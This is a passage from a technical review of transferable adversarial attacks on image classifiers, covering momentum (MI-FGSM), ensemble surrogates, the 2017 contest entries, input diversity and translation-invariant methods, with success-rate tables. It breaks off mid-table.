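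Later groups have reproduced the gain on newer networks. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) built adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 with the same budget and number of steps. These fooled Inception v3 18.5 per cent of the time without momentum and 36.3 per cent with it. Against a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the rates were 6.8 and 12.5 per cent. Examples built on the transformer fooled the ResNet 18.0 per cent of the time without momentum and 41.2 per cent with it. Momentum roughly doubles the success rate, which can be very low without it. MI-FGSM averages 38.3 per cent in the benchmark of *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026).

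### Decay factor, number of steps and budget

Dong and colleagues tested decay factors from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, holding the other settings fixed and using Inception v3 as the surrogate. Transfer to each of the three other normally trained networks peaked at a decay factor near 1. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, repeated the test with 10,000 images and VGG-16 as the surrogate and found the best values at 1.0 and 1.2. An attack therefore transfers better when it weights many gradients roughly equally than when it uses only the latest gradient (a decay factor of 0) or mostly the first (a decay factor well above 1).

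The number of steps affects transfer, mostly for I-FGSM. As Dong and colleagues increased the steps from one to ten, the transfer of I-FGSM gradually declined, while that of MI-FGSM stayed high. Tao and colleagues (2026) tested up to twenty steps, using a ResNet-50 to attack Inception v3. I-FGSM's success rate peaked at 37.1 per cent at two steps and fell to 15.5 per cent at twenty. MI-FGSM's also fell, but it was steadier, so momentum slows the decline without preventing it.

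Comparing I-FGSM and MI-FGSM at ten steps favours momentum. With the usual settings, Zhang and colleagues found average success rates of 36.1 per cent for I-FGSM and 55.6 for MI-FGSM, a gap of almost 20 points. When they tuned each attack separately, I-FGSM reached 51.6 per cent and MI-FGSM 56.7, so most of the gap closed because I-FGSM improved. An attacker who cares only about transfer and is willing to stop very early can get most of the benefit without momentum. With momentum, the attacker doesn't need to know when to stop, which is useful when they can't test the attack on the victim model.

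Dong and colleagues tried every budget from 1 to 40 and measured transfer to ResNet-152. Success grew roughly linearly for all three attacks, and fastest for MI-FGSM. They concluded that momentum lets an attacker reach a given success rate with a smaller, less visible change. The comparison is flawed because they fixed the step size at 1 and let the number of steps grow with the budget, so at larger budgets I-FGSM ran for dozens of steps, where it does worst. Whether the change is less visible depends on how one measures visibility.

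### Steadier directions and poor local maxima

Dong and colleagues attribute the result to momentum steadying the direction of the attack and helping it escape poor local maxima. To support the first claim, they measured the cosine similarity between the changes made in successive steps, which is 1 if two changes point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM throughout.

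The measurement confirms that momentum steadies the update direction as its designers intended, but it was almost certain to do so, because with $\mu = 1$ the totals at two successive steps share every term except the newest. In the two-pixel example, the first two steps of I-FGSM are (2, 2) and (2, −2), with a cosine similarity of 0, while those of MI-FGSM are identical. Steadiness also cannot fully explain why MI-FGSM transfers well. A decay factor of 2 should make the direction even steadier, and FGSM never changes direction, yet both transfer worse than MI-FGSM with $\mu = 1$.

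The argument about local maxima builds on Liu and colleagues' maps of the labels that networks give to points around an image. Different networks have broadly similar boundaries between classes, but each also has small pockets where it alone gives a wrong answer. An attack that greedily increases the loss on one surrogate can end up in such a pocket, where the image completely fools the surrogate but no other network. On this argument, momentum would carry the image past small pockets towards wrong answers that many networks share.

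This fits the decline of I-FGSM with more steps, and the step-by-step loss curves that Tao and colleagues recorded in 2026 show both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM overfitting the surrogate. But Dong and colleagues did not locate any pockets or show that momentum leaves them. Work on optimisation also gives a reason to doubt that these attacks settle in a maximum at all, because the sign function makes each step equally long however close the peak is. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel has moved by 3, and the step size is 1.6. The pixel moves to 1.6, then 3.2, and keeps alternating between the two. Tao and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that this can prevent convergence even on the simplest functions, and that momentum with a sign step has the same problem.

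The 2026 paper by the same lead author replaces the sign with per-pixel steps that can only shrink. Transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 rose from 36.3 to 41.3 per cent, a modest gain which suggests that overshooting is part of the problem. The paper's convergence proof assumes that the loss is concave near the image. Under that assumption there are no poor local maxima to escape there, so the proof has no bearing on Dong and colleagues' explanation.

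Another explanation is that momentum helps by preserving early gradients. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information*, argue that gradients computed close to the original image transfer best, and that later ones are increasingly specific to the surrogate. They ran extra steps near the original image, kept only the accumulated gradient, and started the real attack with it. One extra step noticeably improved transfer, and the benefit levelled off after about five. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that starting MI-FGSM with momentum from five preliminary steps raised its average success rate from 55.6 to 60.7 per cent. On this view, I-FGSM does best with two steps because it stops before its gradients become too specific to the surrogate, and MI-FGSM still transfers well after ten because the early gradients still count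 in the total. This would make normalisation more important than it looks, since without it the early gradients would usually be too small to matter.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) measures how much the effects of changing different pixels in the finished perturbation depend on each other. If changing either of two pixels alone moves the classifier 1 unit towards a wrong answer, and changing both moves it 5, their interaction is 3. A perturbation with many such interactions is closely fitted to the model it was made on. Across pairs of ResNets and DenseNets, perturbations with larger average interactions transferred worse. Adding a penalty on interactions to the attack improved transfer, so the relationship is more than a correlation.

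Wang and colleagues also proved that momentum lowers the average interaction compared with an ordinary multi-step attack. Their proof applies to a modified version of MI-FGSM, which averages past gradients instead of adding them up and omits the normalisation and sign steps. They made these changes to keep its perturbations similar in size to those of I-FGSM, because interactions grow or shrink with the size of the perturbation.

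### A larger change under the same budget

Dong and colleagues briefly note that steadier update directions also make the perturbation larger in L2 norm, which may help transfer. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it counts every pixel, whereas the budget ε limits only the largest change. In the two-pixel example, both attacks stay within the budget of 8. I-FGSM ends at (8, 0), with an L2 norm of 8, and MI-FGSM ends at (8, 8), with an L2 norm of 11.3, which is 41 per cent larger.

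Momentum also enlarges the perturbation on real images. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, measured the root-mean-square change per pixel value, which is the L2 norm adjusted for image size. With a budget of 16, it was about 7 for a plain iterative attack and about 12 with momentum. FGSM comes close to 16 because it pushes every pixel to the limit. Ten steps of 1.6 with random signs would give about 5, which indicates how much of a plain iterative attack's movement cancels out. *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (2020) attributes the enlargement to the fixed sign step, which moves pixels with a small accumulated gradient as far as those with a large one. For attacks transferred from a ResNet-34 to Inception v3 at a budget of 8, Tao and colleagues reported in 2025 that momentum raised the success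 rate from 20.6 to 36.8 per cent. It also raised the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much a set of images differs from the originals, from 11.7 to 30.3.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether perturbation size was the cause, using seven optimisation methods, four surrogates and nine victims. When they stopped each attack at a set value of the surrogate's loss, momentum did no better than plain gradient steps, and methods that produced larger perturbations generally transferred better. Next they added a loss term that rewards a larger L2 norm, and transfer rose for every method. Finally they tuned all the attacks to a root-mean-square change of 15, and almost all of them transferred equally well. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of transfer in realistic settings, likewise found that transfer depends closely on the L2 norm and hardly at all on the largest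 change to any one pixel.

This is strong evidence that the size of the change explains much of the gap between MI-FGSM and I-FGSM, though probably not all of it. An average change of 15 under a limit of 16 puts nearly every pixel at the limit, and attacks may differ more when they have more room. FGSM is stronger evidence that size isn't the full explanation, because it makes the largest change of all but transferred to Inception v4 only 28.2 per cent of the time, against 48.8 per cent for MI-FGSM.

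An experiment in the appendix of Dong and colleagues supports the same point under a different rule. They limited the perturbation's L2 norm instead of the largest change to any pixel, which allows an average change of 16 and lets single pixels change by more. The one-step attack uses this whole allowance at once. The momentum attack takes ten steps of a tenth that size, so its perturbation is as large only if every step points the same way. When built on Inception v3, the one-step attack fooled Inception v4 41.0 per cent of the time, the plain iterative attack 39.9 and the momentum attack 67.6. The momentum attack beat the one-step attack by more than 26 points with a perturbation no larger, so it must have found a better direction.

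The results suggest that momentum helps in two ways. It keeps successive updates to a pixel from cancelling out, which makes the total change larger, and it averages gradients from several points on the attack's path, which gives the change a more useful direction. The first effect accounts for much of the lead over I-FGSM and the second for the lead over FGSM. The larger change also undermines the claim that momentum makes attacks harder to see, because MI-FGSM alters the image more at the same ε, even though it needs a smaller ε to transfer equally well.

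### Training an image on models

At the end of their paper, Dong and colleagues compare building an adversarial example to training a classifier, with the roles of model and data swapped. This way of thinking about transfer has outlasted their explanations of momentum.

| Training a classifier | Building an adversarial example |
|---|---|
| Adjust the weights, hold the images fixed | Adjust the pixels, hold the models fixed |
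| Training images | Surrogate models |
| New images | Victim models |
| Accuracy on the training images | White-box success rate |
| Accuracy on new images (generalisation) | Transfer |

In these terms, FGSM "underfits" the surrogate, because a single step is too crude even to fool the model it was computed on, and I-FGSM "overfits" it. Overfitting is to be expected, because an attack on one surrogate fits hundreds of thousands of pixel values to a single training example. Momentum often helps trained models generalise, and so does more data, which here means more surrogates. Dong and colleagues suggested that other methods for improving generalisation should also help attacks transfer.

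The analogy has been a good source of ideas. *SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks, still describes methods that steady the gradient as ways to avoid overfitting the surrogate, and compares attacks on altered copies of an image to enlarging a training set with altered copies of its images. The analogy also helps explain later results. People who train networks often stop early, before the model begins to memorise its data, and stopping I-FGSM after two steps limits overfitting in the same way.

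The analogy with generalisation is less reliable as an explanation. Generalisation theory assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from one source, but the networks in these experiments had learned from the same ImageNet photographs, and several came from the same family of designs. Success on a new model may therefore reflect how similar the models are as much as how good the attack is. The ensemble-trained networks, which MI-FGSM fooled only 17 per cent of the time, resemble test images from a different source than the training set. Better optimisation on one ordinary surrogate does little to overcome that difference. The analogy suggests including some ensemble-trained models among those used to craft the attack.

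## Attacking several models at once, and what Tsinghua submitted

Even with momentum, attacks built on a single surrogate usually failed to fool the ensemble-trained networks. Dong and colleagues did better by attacking several surrogates together, an idea they took from Liu and colleagues. They changed the point at which the attack combines the models.

### Logits, probabilities or losses

The softmax function turns the logits $l_k(x)$ of each surrogate $k$ into probabilities $p_k$ by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. An attacker can average the models' logits, their probabilities or their losses, using weights $w_k$ that sum to 1:

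$$J_{\text{logits}} = -\log\Big[\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, l_k(x)\Big)\Big]_y$$

$$J_{\text{prob}} = -\log\Big(\sum_k w_k\, p_k(y \mid x)\Big)$$

$$J_{\text{loss}} = \sum_k w_k \big(-\log p_k(y \mid x)\big)$$

Liu and colleagues had averaged probabilities, and Dong and colleagues proposed averaging logits. MI-FGSM is otherwise unchanged and still adds the gradient of the combined loss to the running total. All three versions need the same amount of computation, one pass through each model per step.

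Dong and colleagues prefer logits because they capture the logarithmic relationships between a model's probabilities. They argue that averaging logits therefore keeps the fine detail of every model's output and makes a shared weakness easier to find. They present the advantage of logits as an empirical finding.

A more concrete reason, inferred from the gradient formulas, may be that the three losses weight the models differently. Suppose there are only two classes and two equally weighted surrogates, A and B. A model's margin is the correct class's logit minus the other logit. All three losses push both margins down, but the factor multiplying each margin's gradient depends on the loss. If $p$ is the probability that a model gives the correct class, the factor is proportional to $1-p$ when the attacker averages losses and to $p(1-p)$ when the attacker averages probabilities. When the attacker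 averages logits, the factor is the same for both models. The table shows the influence of A relative to B.

| Probability of the correct class | Averaging logits | Averaging probabilities | Averaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.9, B 0.999 | 1 : 1 | 90 : 1 | 100 : 1 |
| A 0.01, B 0.9 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 9 | 10 : 1 |

In the first row, both models are right but A is less confident. Averaging probabilities or losses then attacks A almost alone and makes little use of the second surrogate. In the second row, the image already fools A, yet averaging losses still directs most of the attack at A. Averaging logits always weights the two margins equally. With a thousand classes the algebra is longer, but the factors for averaged logits are still the same for every model. The drawback is that a network whose logits react more strongly to small pixel changes has more influence, and the attack never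 concentrates on whichever model it has not yet fooled.

For targeted attacks, the contest team FatFingers found that averaging losses beat averaging probabilities at a given number of steps. They argue in Kurakin and colleagues that $J_{\text{loss}}$ is never smaller than $J_{\text{prob}}$, so lowering $J_{\text{loss}}$ also limits $J_{\text{prob}}$, and that a sum of separate losses is easier to optimise. This argument doesn't carry over to non-targeted attacks, which try to raise the loss, because raising an upper bound need not raise the quantity it bounds. The factors above also favour averaging losses. In a targeted attack, $p$ is the probability of the chosen label, and $p(1-p)$ is tiny for a model that gives this label almost no chance. Averaging probabilities therefore gives little weight to the models furthest from being fooled, while averaging losses gives them more.

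### Fooling an ordinary network left out of the attack

To compare the three methods, Dong and colleagues held out one of their four ordinary networks as the victim and attacked the other three with equal weights. The budget was 16, and the iterative attacks ran for ten steps. The table gives success rates against the victim, in per cent.

| Victim | FGSM, logits | I-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, probabilities | MI-FGSM, losses |
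|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7 | 72.1 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 81.9 |
| Inception v4 | 39.9 | 61.0 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 38.8 | 54.4 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9 | 43.5 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Averaging the models' logits gave the best transfer for every attack and every victim model. It beat averaging their probabilities by a mean of 7 points for I-FGSM and about 3 for MI-FGSM, so the choice matters less with momentum.

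Adding surrogates helped about as much as adding momentum. Going from one surrogate to three raised I-FGSM's average success rate from 24.2 to 57.8 per cent and MI-FGSM's from 52.4 to 78.8. With three surrogates, I-FGSM beat FGSM by nearly 18 points, although it had lost to FGSM with one. The belief that iterative attacks transfer worse than one-step attacks therefore held mainly for attacks built on a single surrogate, as the results of Liu and colleagues had already suggested.

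The victims in this test were new to the attack but fairly similar to the surrogates. Three of the four networks are Inceptions, counting Inception ResNet v2, a hybrid of the two designs. Two of the three surrogates were Inceptions when Inception v3 was the victim, while all three were when ResNet-152 was the victim, and the success rate against ResNet-152 was 18 points lower. Similarity also seemed to matter with a single surrogate. MI-FGSM examples built on the other two Inceptions fooled Inception v3 65.6 and 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with 53.6 per cent for those built on ResNet-152. The 87.9 per cent is best read as the success rate against an unseen network of a familiar design, trained on the same photographs as the surrogates.

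### Fooling an adversarially trained network left out of the attack

Dong and colleagues then repeated the test with all seven of their networks, including the three ensemble-trained ones. Each time they held out one ensemble-trained network and attacked the other six, averaging their logits with equal weights and running the iterative attacks for 20 steps. They refer to the two ensemble-trained versions of Inception v3 as ens3 and ens4, after the groups of models used to train them.

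| Victim | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Closest relatives among the surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 ens3 | 15.4 | 18.6 | 37.6 | Inception v3 ens4, ordinary Inception v3 |
| Inception v3 ens4 | 15.0 | 18.7 | 40.3 | Inception v3 ens3, ordinary Inception v3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained | 6.4 | 9.9 | 23.3 | Ordinary Inception ResNet v2 |

The best single surrogate had reached 26.1, 21.7 and 15.7 per cent against these three victims. Dong and colleagues concluded that the most robust ImageNet models they knew of were vulnerable to black-box attack. That is a fair description of defences that fail on a quarter to two fifths of attacked images. They still held up much better than the six surrogates, which MI-FGSM fooled more than 99 per cent of the time.

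The attacker also had an unusual advantage against ens3 and ens4, because the surrogates for each included the other. The two models share an architecture, a training set and a training method, and differ only in the other models that supplied adversarial examples during training. Someone attacking an unknown robust model would rarely have such a similar surrogate. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 had no such surrogate and gave the lowest success rate, but it had also been the hardest model to attack with each surrogate alone, so the lack of a similar surrogate may not be the cause.

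Sangxia Huang's contest results suggest that an attacker doesn't need a surrogate that closely resembles the target. His images fooled ens3 and ens4 about 60 per cent of the time at the same perturbation budget, though neither model was among his surrogates. He required only that Inception v3 classify the original photographs correctly, so ens3 and ens4 would have misclassified some of them without any attack. That probably explains only part of the gap of about 20 points between his attack and Tsinghua's. The rest may come from his use of randomly distorted copies of the image, which Tsinghua's attack lacked.

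A looser limit on the perturbation made the defences look much weaker. When Dong and colleagues limited the L2 norm instead of the largest change to a pixel, the L2 version of MI-FGSM fooled the three ensemble-trained victims 59.8, 66.5 and 56.4 per cent of the time. The plain iterative attack did worse than the one-step attack against all three, even with six surrogates. The old trade-off therefore still partly held against robust victims, and momentum overcame it.

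A test by Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who entered the contest with a median filter, helps explain why an attacker would use both ordinary and adversarially trained networks as surrogates. He used a slower optimisation-based attack with a budget of 16. His percentages are consistent with a sample of 160 images, so small differences mean little. An attack on seven ordinary networks fooled an unseen ordinary Inception v4 80.6 per cent of the time, but the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 only 23.8 per cent. An attack on four adversarially trained networks fooled those four at least 94 per cent of the time, but Inception v4 only 21.9 per cent. When he attacked nine networks of both kinds together, he fooled Inception v4 62.5 per cent of the time and the adversarially trained surrogates at least 95 per cent. The two kinds of network shared only some weaknesses, and attacking both together transferred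 less well to Inception v4 than attacking ordinary networks alone.

### The non-targeted entry

Tsinghua's non-targeted entry ran MI-FGSM for ten steps with a decay factor of 1, averaging the logits of eight public networks.

| Surrogate | Training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 1/7.25 |
| Inception v4 | Ordinary | 1/7.25 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 1/7.25 |
| ResNet (152 or 101 layers) | Ordinary | 1/7.25 |
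| Inception v3 ens3 | Ensemble adversarial | 1/7.25 |
| Inception v3 ens4 | Ensemble adversarial | 1/7.25 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble adversarial | 1/7.25 |
| Inception v3 | Adversarial, on its own examples | 0.25/7.25 |

The two published descriptions differ on which ResNet the team used. Dong and colleagues list the 152-layer network from their experiments, while the team's account in Kurakin and colleagues lists a 101-layer one. The difference is minor because both networks belong to the same family, but Dong and colleagues' experiments may not have used exactly the set of models that won.

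Ordinary networks have 55 per cent of the total weight and adversarially trained ones 45 per cent. Neither account explains why the last network gets only a quarter of a full share. Tramèr's group had found signs of gradient masking in that network, so its gradients may have been less useful, but this is a guess.

Sharma and colleagues, who won both attack tracks a year later, write that the Tsinghua team chose its surrogate models mainly by how likely defenders were to use them. They add that under the contest's time limit, each extra model meant fewer steps. Eight models and ten steps require 80 gradient computations per image.

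Other teams saved time by changing the surrogates during the attack. FatFingers dropped a model from a step once its loss was small enough. Huang noticed that ordinary networks were usually fooled after three or four steps while adversarially trained ones took longer, so he decided in advance which models to attack at each step. Tsinghua used the same set of weights throughout.

### The targeted entry

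For the targeted track, the team changed the update rule. The loss now measures how badly the surrogates' output fits the chosen label $y^*$, so the attack has to reduce it:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y^*)}{\mathrm{std}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y^*))}$$

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{Clip}_{[-2,2]}(\mathrm{round}(g_{t+1}))\big)$$

The formula uses pixel values from 0 to 1. It divides each gradient by its standard deviation instead of its L1 norm, which makes a typical entry about 1 in size. It then rounds the running total to the nearest whole number and limits it to the range from −2 to 2. If three pixels have totals of 0.3, −1.2 and 2.7, the rounded values are 0, −1 and 3, and the 3 is reduced to 2. The first pixel does not change, the second rises by $\alpha$ and the third falls by $2\alpha$. The sign function would have moved all three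 by the same amount. The team says it made this change because five possible values allow a larger search space than the sign function does. If $\alpha$ is still $\varepsilon/T$, a pixel that keeps taking double steps can exceed the budget, but the organisers clipped such changes.

The entry used two sets of surrogates, depending on the budget it received. The decay factor was 1 in both cases.

| Budget | Surrogates and weights | Steps |
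|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | Inception v3 (1/3), ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 (2/3) | 40 |
| 8 or more | Inception v3 (4/11), ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 (4/11), adversarially trained Inception v3 (1/11), Inception v3 ens3 (1/11), Inception v3 ens4 (1/11) | 20 |

The smallest of the contest's four budgets, 4, was the only one below 8, so the two-model version ran only at that budget. It needed 80 gradient computations per image, as many as the non-targeted entry, and the five-model version needed 100. The targeted attack therefore used about as much computation as the non-targeted one, but ran more steps on fewer networks.

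It did so because it had seen no transfer in its targeted tests and therefore aimed only at commonly used public networks. The heaviest weights went to Inception v3, an obvious starting point for a defender, and to the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2. The latter was the organisers' best baseline, and the runner-up's defence was built on it.

Dong and colleagues report some targeted transfer in their appendix, but under much easier conditions. With six surrogates, 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 48, three times the contest's maximum, MI-FGSM got the chosen label from an unseen ordinary network 11.4 to 17.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 to 9.0 per cent for I-FGSM. Against an unseen ensemble-trained network, MI-FGSM succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. The surrogates gave the chosen label more than 99 per cent of the time. Dong and colleagues left targeted transfer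 to adversarially trained models as an open problem.

### How much of the two wins was transfer to unknown models

According to the team's own report, the targeted win is not evidence that the attack transfers to unknown models, and later tests by Sharma and colleagues support this. They reran the targeted attack while preparing for the 2018 contest, which had a budget of 32. After 1,000 steps, far more than the contest allowed, the attack produced the chosen label every time on Inception v3 and 96.4 per cent of the time on the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, both of which were surrogates. On NASNet, a newer network that was not a surrogate, it did so 0.52 per cent of the time.

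In the same tests, the targeted attack succeeded only 0.84 per cent of the time against the 2017 runner-up's defence, which just added random resizing and padding to one of these surrogates. It never succeeded against Tsinghua's own denoiser. Tsinghua's targeted score of 0.40 therefore probably came mostly from entries that ran a public network with little or no added protection. If the attack had always succeeded against such entries and never against the rest, the score would mean that about 42 of the 105 defences were of this kind. The actual success rates must have been more mixed, but the published scores do not give them for individual defences.

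Targeted transfer was possible, but the methods available in 2017 failed at it under the contest's limits on perturbation size and computing. In 2018, Sharma and colleagues blurred the gradient and randomly resized the image during the attack, and got the chosen label from NASNet 45.9 per cent of the time in only ten steps.

The non-targeted win involved more real transfer. Sharma and colleagues also reran that attack on eight surrogates, with seven steps, and it fooled NASNet 92.9 per cent of the time. NASNet was designed by automated search, so it was not just another Inception model. However, it had ordinary training, and the perturbation budget was twice the 2017 maximum.

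The non-targeted score of 0.78 against defended models is harder to interpret. The attack had fooled unseen ensemble-trained networks only 23 to 40 per cent of the time at a budget of 16, and the contest's budgets averaged 10. Tsinghua's score would probably have been much lower if the leading defences had all used robust networks the attackers did not have. But many defenders started from networks in the surrogate set, which the attack was almost certain to fool unless something in front of the network disturbed the image. Fooling a public network behind a filter or a random resizing layer is only partial transfer, because the attacker knows the classifier but not the whole defence. Separating this from transfer to unknown classifiers would require the attack's success rate against each defence and the networks each defence used.

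## Input diversity and translation invariance, 2018 to 2019

In 2018 Cihang Xie's team turned random resizing and padding, its second-placed defence in the contest, into an attack that outperformed Tsinghua's winning entry. In 2019 Tsinghua's group published an attack based on shifting the image. By combining the two methods, the group fooled the best defences of 2017, including its own prize-winning denoiser, about 80% of the time.

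### Turning a defence into an attack

The defence relied on the idea that iterative attacks overfit to fine details of the network they attack, so slightly resizing an adversarial image should disrupt it. Xie and colleagues resized photographs from 299 pixels a side to a random size of up to 330 and padded them with zeros to 331, which allows 12,528 versions of each photograph. A strong iterative attack made an undefended Inception v3 misclassify all 5,000 photographs. Given randomly resized copies of the attacked images, the same network classified 96.9 per cent correctly. The defence helped less against FGSM, raising accuracy from 33.0 to only 52.4 per cent with a budget of 10.

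*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that an attacker does not have to attack all 12,528 versions at once, which Xie's team had thought computationally impossible. Its attack optimised the image to work on average over randomly drawn versions. With a perturbation budget of about 8, this reduced Inception v3's accuracy behind the defence to 0 per cent, compared with 32.8 per cent under the strongest attack Xie's team had tried. However, the attack needed the network's weights.

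Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, used the idea for transfer. People who train classifiers add altered copies of their photographs to the training set to prevent overfitting, and the team did the same for an attack. At each step, the attack either transforms the current image or leaves it alone:

$$T(x_t; p) = \begin{cases} x_t \text{ randomly resized and padded} & \text{with probability } p \\ x_t & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

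The transformation resizes the image to between 299 and 329 pixels a side and pads it to 330 at a random position. The attack then computes the gradient on the transformed image and adds it to the running total of MI-FGSM:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(T(x_t; p), y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(T(x_t; p), y) \rVert_1}$$

The rest of the update is unchanged. Each pixel of the resized copy is a combination of original pixels, so the chain rule converts the gradient on the copy into a gradient for the original image, the only image the attack modifies. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping, but resizing with padding transferred best.

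Each step uses one random version and one gradient, so input diversity (DI) adds little computation. Averaging over several distorted copies at every step, as Sangxia Huang had done in the contest, multiplies the computation. Momentum does some of that averaging without extra gradient computations, because with $\mu = 1$ the running total adds up gradients from many differently resized copies.

Three settings link the new attack to the older ones.

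| Attack | Transformation probability $p$ | Decay factor $\mu$ | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 | any | 1 |
| I-FGSM | 0 | 0 | several |
| MI-FGSM | 0 | above 0 | several |
| DI alone | above 0 | 0 | several |
| DI with momentum | above 0 | above 0 | several |

As the transformation probability $p$ rises, transfer improves but success on the surrogates falls, because the attack uses the untransformed image less often. Xie and colleagues recommend $p = 1$ against a victim unlike any known network and a moderate value if the victim might be one of the surrogates. They used 0.5 in most experiments.

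The table gives success rates, in per cent, for adversarial examples built on ResNet-152 with a maximum perturbation of 15. The examples were made from 5,000 photographs that all seven networks had classified correctly.

| Victim | I-FGSM | DI alone | MI-FGSM | DI with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 itself (white-box) | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Inception v3 | 20.8 | 53.8 | 50.1 | 78.9 |
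| Inception v4 | 17.2 | 49.0 | 44.1 | 76.5 |
| Inception v3 ens3 | 5.4 | 13.0 | 18.2 | 35.2 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained | 2.8 | 6.9 | 9.0 | 19.0 |

Against ordinary networks, random resizing helped about as much as momentum, and the two together worked much better than either alone. The gains against the ensemble-trained networks were also large in relative terms, but most attacks still failed. ResNet-152 worked best as the surrogate. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, adding random resizing to momentum raised success against the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 only from 4.7 to 7.0 per cent.

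I-FGSM on one surrogate transfers worse with more steps, but when Xie and colleagues attacked six networks together, the transfer of DI alone kept improving from 15 to 31 steps. This is consistent with resizing reducing overfitting, though using six surrogates reduces it too.

### The contest's defences, attacked again

Xie and colleagues rebuilt the three best defences from the contest and added three public networks that had served as baselines. They copied Tsinghua's non-targeted entry, using the same eight surrogates, weights and ten steps, and added DI with $p = 0.4$. They drew budgets from 4 to 16, as the organisers had. The table gives success rates in per cent.

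| Victim | Tsinghua's entry, contest result | Same attack, rerun | With DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua's denoiser (1st) | 13.6 | 14.9 | 20.0 |
| Random resizing and padding (2nd) | 43.2 | 45.7 | 69.8 |
| Anil Thomas (3rd) | 43.9 | 46.6 | 64.4 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 94.4 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained | 93.0 | 95.4 | 92.4 |
| Inception v3 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.9 |
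| Average | 64.2 | 66.4 | 73.0 |

The average success rate rose from 66.4 to 73.0 per cent. This understates the gain against real defences, because the average includes three public networks that were also surrogates and that the attack already fooled nearly every time. Against the top three defences alone, the average rose from 35.7 to 51.4 per cent, while against the public networks it fell from 97.1 to 94.5.

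The gain against the runner-up is the least surprising, because that defence is Xie's own. It puts random resizing and padding in front of a network that was among the surrogates, so the attack was crafted against something close to the defence itself. The third-placed defence used other operations, including JPEG compression, rotation and zooming, so the gain of almost 18 points against it is better evidence that DI helps in general. The attack had little effect on the denoiser.

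The contest results in the first column show how Tsinghua's attack earned its winning score of 0.78. It fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 93.0 per cent of the time, but only 43.2 per cent after Xie's team put random resizing in front of the model. It fooled the denoiser 13.6 per cent of the time, which matches its worst-case score of 0.1364, so Tsinghua's own denoiser was almost certainly the defence that best resisted the attack.

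### From shifted images to a blurred gradient

Tsinghua's next attack appeared in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019). The team began with heat maps of the image regions that contribute most to a classifier's answer. Three ordinary networks of different designs relied on similar regions, while four defended models relied on different ones. The team concluded that an ordinary attack fits its perturbation to the regions its surrogate relies on, so it works against other ordinary networks but not against defended ones. The heat maps illustrate this difference but do not measure how large or common it is.

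To make the perturbation less dependent on exact positions, the team built it to work on many shifted copies of the image at once. Let $T_{ij}$ shift an image by $i$ pixels one way and $j$ the other, with both between $-k$ and $k$, and let $w_{ij}$ be the weight of each copy. The attack maximises

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J(T_{ij}(x^{adv}), y)$$

within the usual budget. Computed directly, this is expensive. With shifts of up to 7 pixels there are 15 × 15 = 225 copies, and each needs its own gradient at every step.

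The team reduced this to one gradient. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one can treat each copy separately. By the chain rule, shifting an image moves each pixel's influence to a new place, so the gradient for the original pixels is the gradient at the shifted copy, shifted back:

$$\nabla_x J(T_{ij}(x), y) = T_{-i-j}\Big(\nabla_{x'} J(x', y)\big|_{x' = T_{ij}(x)}\Big)$$

Next comes the assumption that the gradient at a slightly shifted copy is about the same as the gradient at the original image:

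$$\nabla_{x'} J(x', y)\big|_{x' = T_{ij}(x)} \approx \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

All 225 terms then contain the same gradient, shifted by different amounts and multiplied by different weights. Adding up weighted, shifted copies of one array is a convolution, so the whole sum becomes

$$W * \nabla_x J(x, y), \qquad W_{i,j} = w_{-i-j}$$

where the kernel $W$ is a small grid of weights. In practice the attacker computes the ordinary gradient, blurs it with $W$ and continues with FGSM, MI-FGSM or DI as before. This is the translation-invariant method, or TI.

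In a one-dimensional example, the image has three pixels, the gradient is (3, −1, 2), the kernel is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), and everything outside the image counts as zero.

| Pixel | Calculation | Blurred gradient | Sign before | Sign after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
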